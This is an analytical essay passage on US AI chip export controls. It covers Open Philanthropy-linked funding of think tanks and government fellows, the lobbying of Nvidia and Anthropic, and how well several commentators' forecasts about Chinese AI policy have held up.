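Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put tens of millions of dollars into think tanks that work on AI chips or China policy. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025) records $11.5 million over two years for an institute whose subjects include compute governance. Good Ventures' list of AI risk grants also includes $8.3 million for an AI security programme at the Center for a New American Security. IFP received $9.3 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)*. The foundation also supports a project on enforcing the chip controls, announced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025).

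Much of this money paid for other things. The foundation made the IFP grants under its programme on innovation policy, and IFP also works on immigration and biotechnology. But both Alexander and Mowshowitz rely on IFP's projections of Chinese compute, so when all three agree that chip sales would squander the American advantage, their agreement rests largely on one calculation.

Open Philanthropy also provided $2.9 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that one fellow worked on export controls at BIS and another supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which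 would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it.

The most direct evidence of influence comes from Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and later ran the RAND Corporation. In October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip rules, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. The foundation created CSET, according to an advertisement for jobs there in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

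Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Not everyone with ties to the foundation favours the controls. Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2025) that she had "mixed feelings" about them and that whether they were wise was an "open question", though she thought the United States should continue with them now that it had started.

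Funding of this kind rarely determines a researcher's conclusions, but it does determine which questions get a full-time researcher. That can make one side of an argument look better supported than it is. The foundation has paid for careful work on how smugglers get chips into China. It would be useful to have equally careful work on how the controls affect Chinese willingness to negotiate, which the observers mostly judge by intuition.

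### Are the doomers in charge?

When Congress took up the GAIN AI Act in 2025, Nvidia attacked it as the product of "AI doomers". The grants and the fellows give the charge some basis, but it does not explain why the controls have so much support. The bills' leading sponsors talk about war with China. At a Hudson Institute event, Banks said that "when you're in a war, you don't give your enemy your best weapons", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Representative Brian Mast, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, accused Nvidia of trying to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that hawkish think tanks such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies backed his bill. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in favour of tighter controls, said that America "must win the AI race with China".

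These people have little in common with the alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed, only four of whom called themselves conservative. Conservatives have also organised on their own. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation jointly pressed House leaders in August 2026 to pass the three chip bills. But one of the three, the Foundation for American Innovation, has received $552,500 from Open Philanthropy for policy work on AI safety, followed by a parting grant of $423,500.

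The policy's content is a better test of who is driving it. People worried mainly about loss of control would presumably have also asked for limits on American developers and for conditions under which China could get the chip controls lifted. Washington did very little about either until 2026, but it did adopt the controls, which the hawks wanted too. Safety advocates seem to have supplied expertise to a coalition that would have wanted the controls anyway, though perhaps in a cruder form and somewhat later.

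Anthropic's interest is more direct. It gains from the chip controls and would also gain from the "crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" that Amodei called for in the summer of 2026. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic was absent from an industry statement defending openly released models, although the company says it has never advocated banning them. Amodei has also changed his emphasis. In 2017, before he ran a company, he said that technology races can raise the risk of safety catastrophes.

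Nvidia has far more money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that an open Chinese market would be worth $50 billion, more than 1,600 times the grants above to the four named think tanks. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*, but Huang has since accepted that smuggling happens. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that people who publish work against Nvidia's interests fear retaliation, including attempts to get them fired. He acknowledges that he has "no smoking gun", according to *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speach*. But if researchers are holding back, the published debate understates the case for the controls, which is the opposite of the bias that the foundation's grants would produce.

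### Four forecasts against the record

Alexander's November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post makes several definite claims about China, so it is a good test of the observers' picture of the country. One claim is that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence". He reasoned that if they did, they would not be so relaxed about American AI being a year or two ahead. Beijing's 2026 decision to ration the H200 fits this claim well, since a government that expected superintelligence soon is unlikely to have left the chips in Hong Kong.

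This claim is becoming outdated, though. Rendall and colleagues cite, in a footnote, an NBC News report from October 2025, a month before Alexander's post, that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that loss of control had risen on the government's agenda. In September 2025, people involved in drafting policy had told him that they were thinking about such risks but had not yet formed a view. Alexander was mostly right about the government, which seems undecided. He made an exception for DeepSeek's founder, and other Chinese developers may now be exceptions too.

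He did worse on the gap between American and Chinese models, which he put at one to two years. The gap had averaged about seven months since 2023, so his estimate was already too high when he published it. Counting unreleased American models might bring the gap up to the lower end of his range. The mistake matters because it makes every delay to American AI look less harmful than it is.

Alexander also predicted that if America sold China chips, the Chinese would "both use our chips and develop their own". This seems to deserve half a mark, because China did develop its own chips but Beijing kept out most of the H200s. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in Biden's National Security Council, explained in the same ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese regulators worried about the leverage that purchases would give Washington. Alexander could have foreseen this, since he wrote that China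 is obsessed with self-sufficiency. He took that as a reason why China would keep building chips, but didn't consider that it might also refuse to buy them.

Mowshowitz's forecast of how long the H200 would outclass Chinese chips has held so far. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing likewise said that China would not field a chip as capable until 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mowshowitz took some of his material from the council's specialists.

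Four prominent claims are too few to show how often these observers are right, and professional China-watchers have also made wrong predictions. In May, Sheehan had "very low expectations" of a bargain that included a hotline for when something goes wrong, but by September the two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents. He could fairly reply that nobody has yet shown that the channel works.

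### Who has been to China?

Nobody seems to have counted how many of these writers read Chinese. Alexander says in a footnote that his account of Chinese strategy came mostly from personal conversations, though it resembled what two other analysts had concluded. He is honest about his sources, but a belief can circulate among a few dozen well-informed Americans without anyone checking it in Beijing. The foundation seems to have noticed the shortage of China expertise, as ChinaTalk's advertisement in May was for grantmakers with a China background.

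Specialist knowledge narrows the disagreements but doesn't end them. Sheehan suggested to Gewirtz that China worries less than America about foreign terrorists using AI, because it doesn't feel besieged by them. Gewirtz called this "a bad take" and described the Communist Party as obsessed with worst cases. Both men know China well, so an outsider who quoted only one of them would sound authoritative.

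Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in 2026 and reported on the trip in three episodes. The first covers daily life and Chinese AI products, and the second covers research, company practice and regulation. The third, *Nathan Goes to China #3*, was recorded shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington and contains his conclusions about policy.

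Labenz came back convinced that China has a real culture of AI safety, with much the same research as in the West, and that it is "plain wrong" to say the Chinese will never slow down. Nobody he met talked about AI as a race. But he promised not to name the people he spoke to, so listeners cannot tell how close any of them are to power. People willing to meet an American podcaster about AI are also unlikely to be typical. Sheehan, who also takes Chinese safety work seriously, said in May that Chinese companies' testing for the most severe risks was nowhere near the American level. He thought this was partly because complying with government rules made them less inclined to run voluntary tests.

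Labenz says he remains sceptical of chip controls after the trip, whereas Sebastian Mallaby says his own tour of China was part of what turned him against them. Labenz grants that the controls will extend the American lead for a while, and his evidence is mixed. A chip shortage forced Moonshot to suspend new paid subscriptions to Kimi K3, but the Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat model on domestic chips. Labenz disclosed that Anthropic is one of his sponsors before disagreeing with it.

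Labenz worries most that the controls will push the two countries onto such different technology that neither can tell what the other's AI can do. He thinks this uncertainty could turn competition into a cold war or a shooting war. He would therefore trade chips, and perhaps some knowledge of how to make them, for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar power and robotics. He makes an exception for anyone who is very confident that superintelligence is near and that their own side's version will go well.

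It is dangerous for the US and China to know little about each other's AI, but selling chips to China is unlikely to fix that. Americans can test Kimi K3 because its weights are public, whatever chips Moonshot trained it on, and China would learn nothing more about unreleased American models by buying H200s.

Labenz says the export controls have discouraged joint work between American and Chinese safety researchers, and he also wants the US government to state plainly that rules about chips are not meant to prevent it. Supporters of the controls could agree to that without selling China any processors, and the observers would have more Chinese colleagues who could correct their mistakes.
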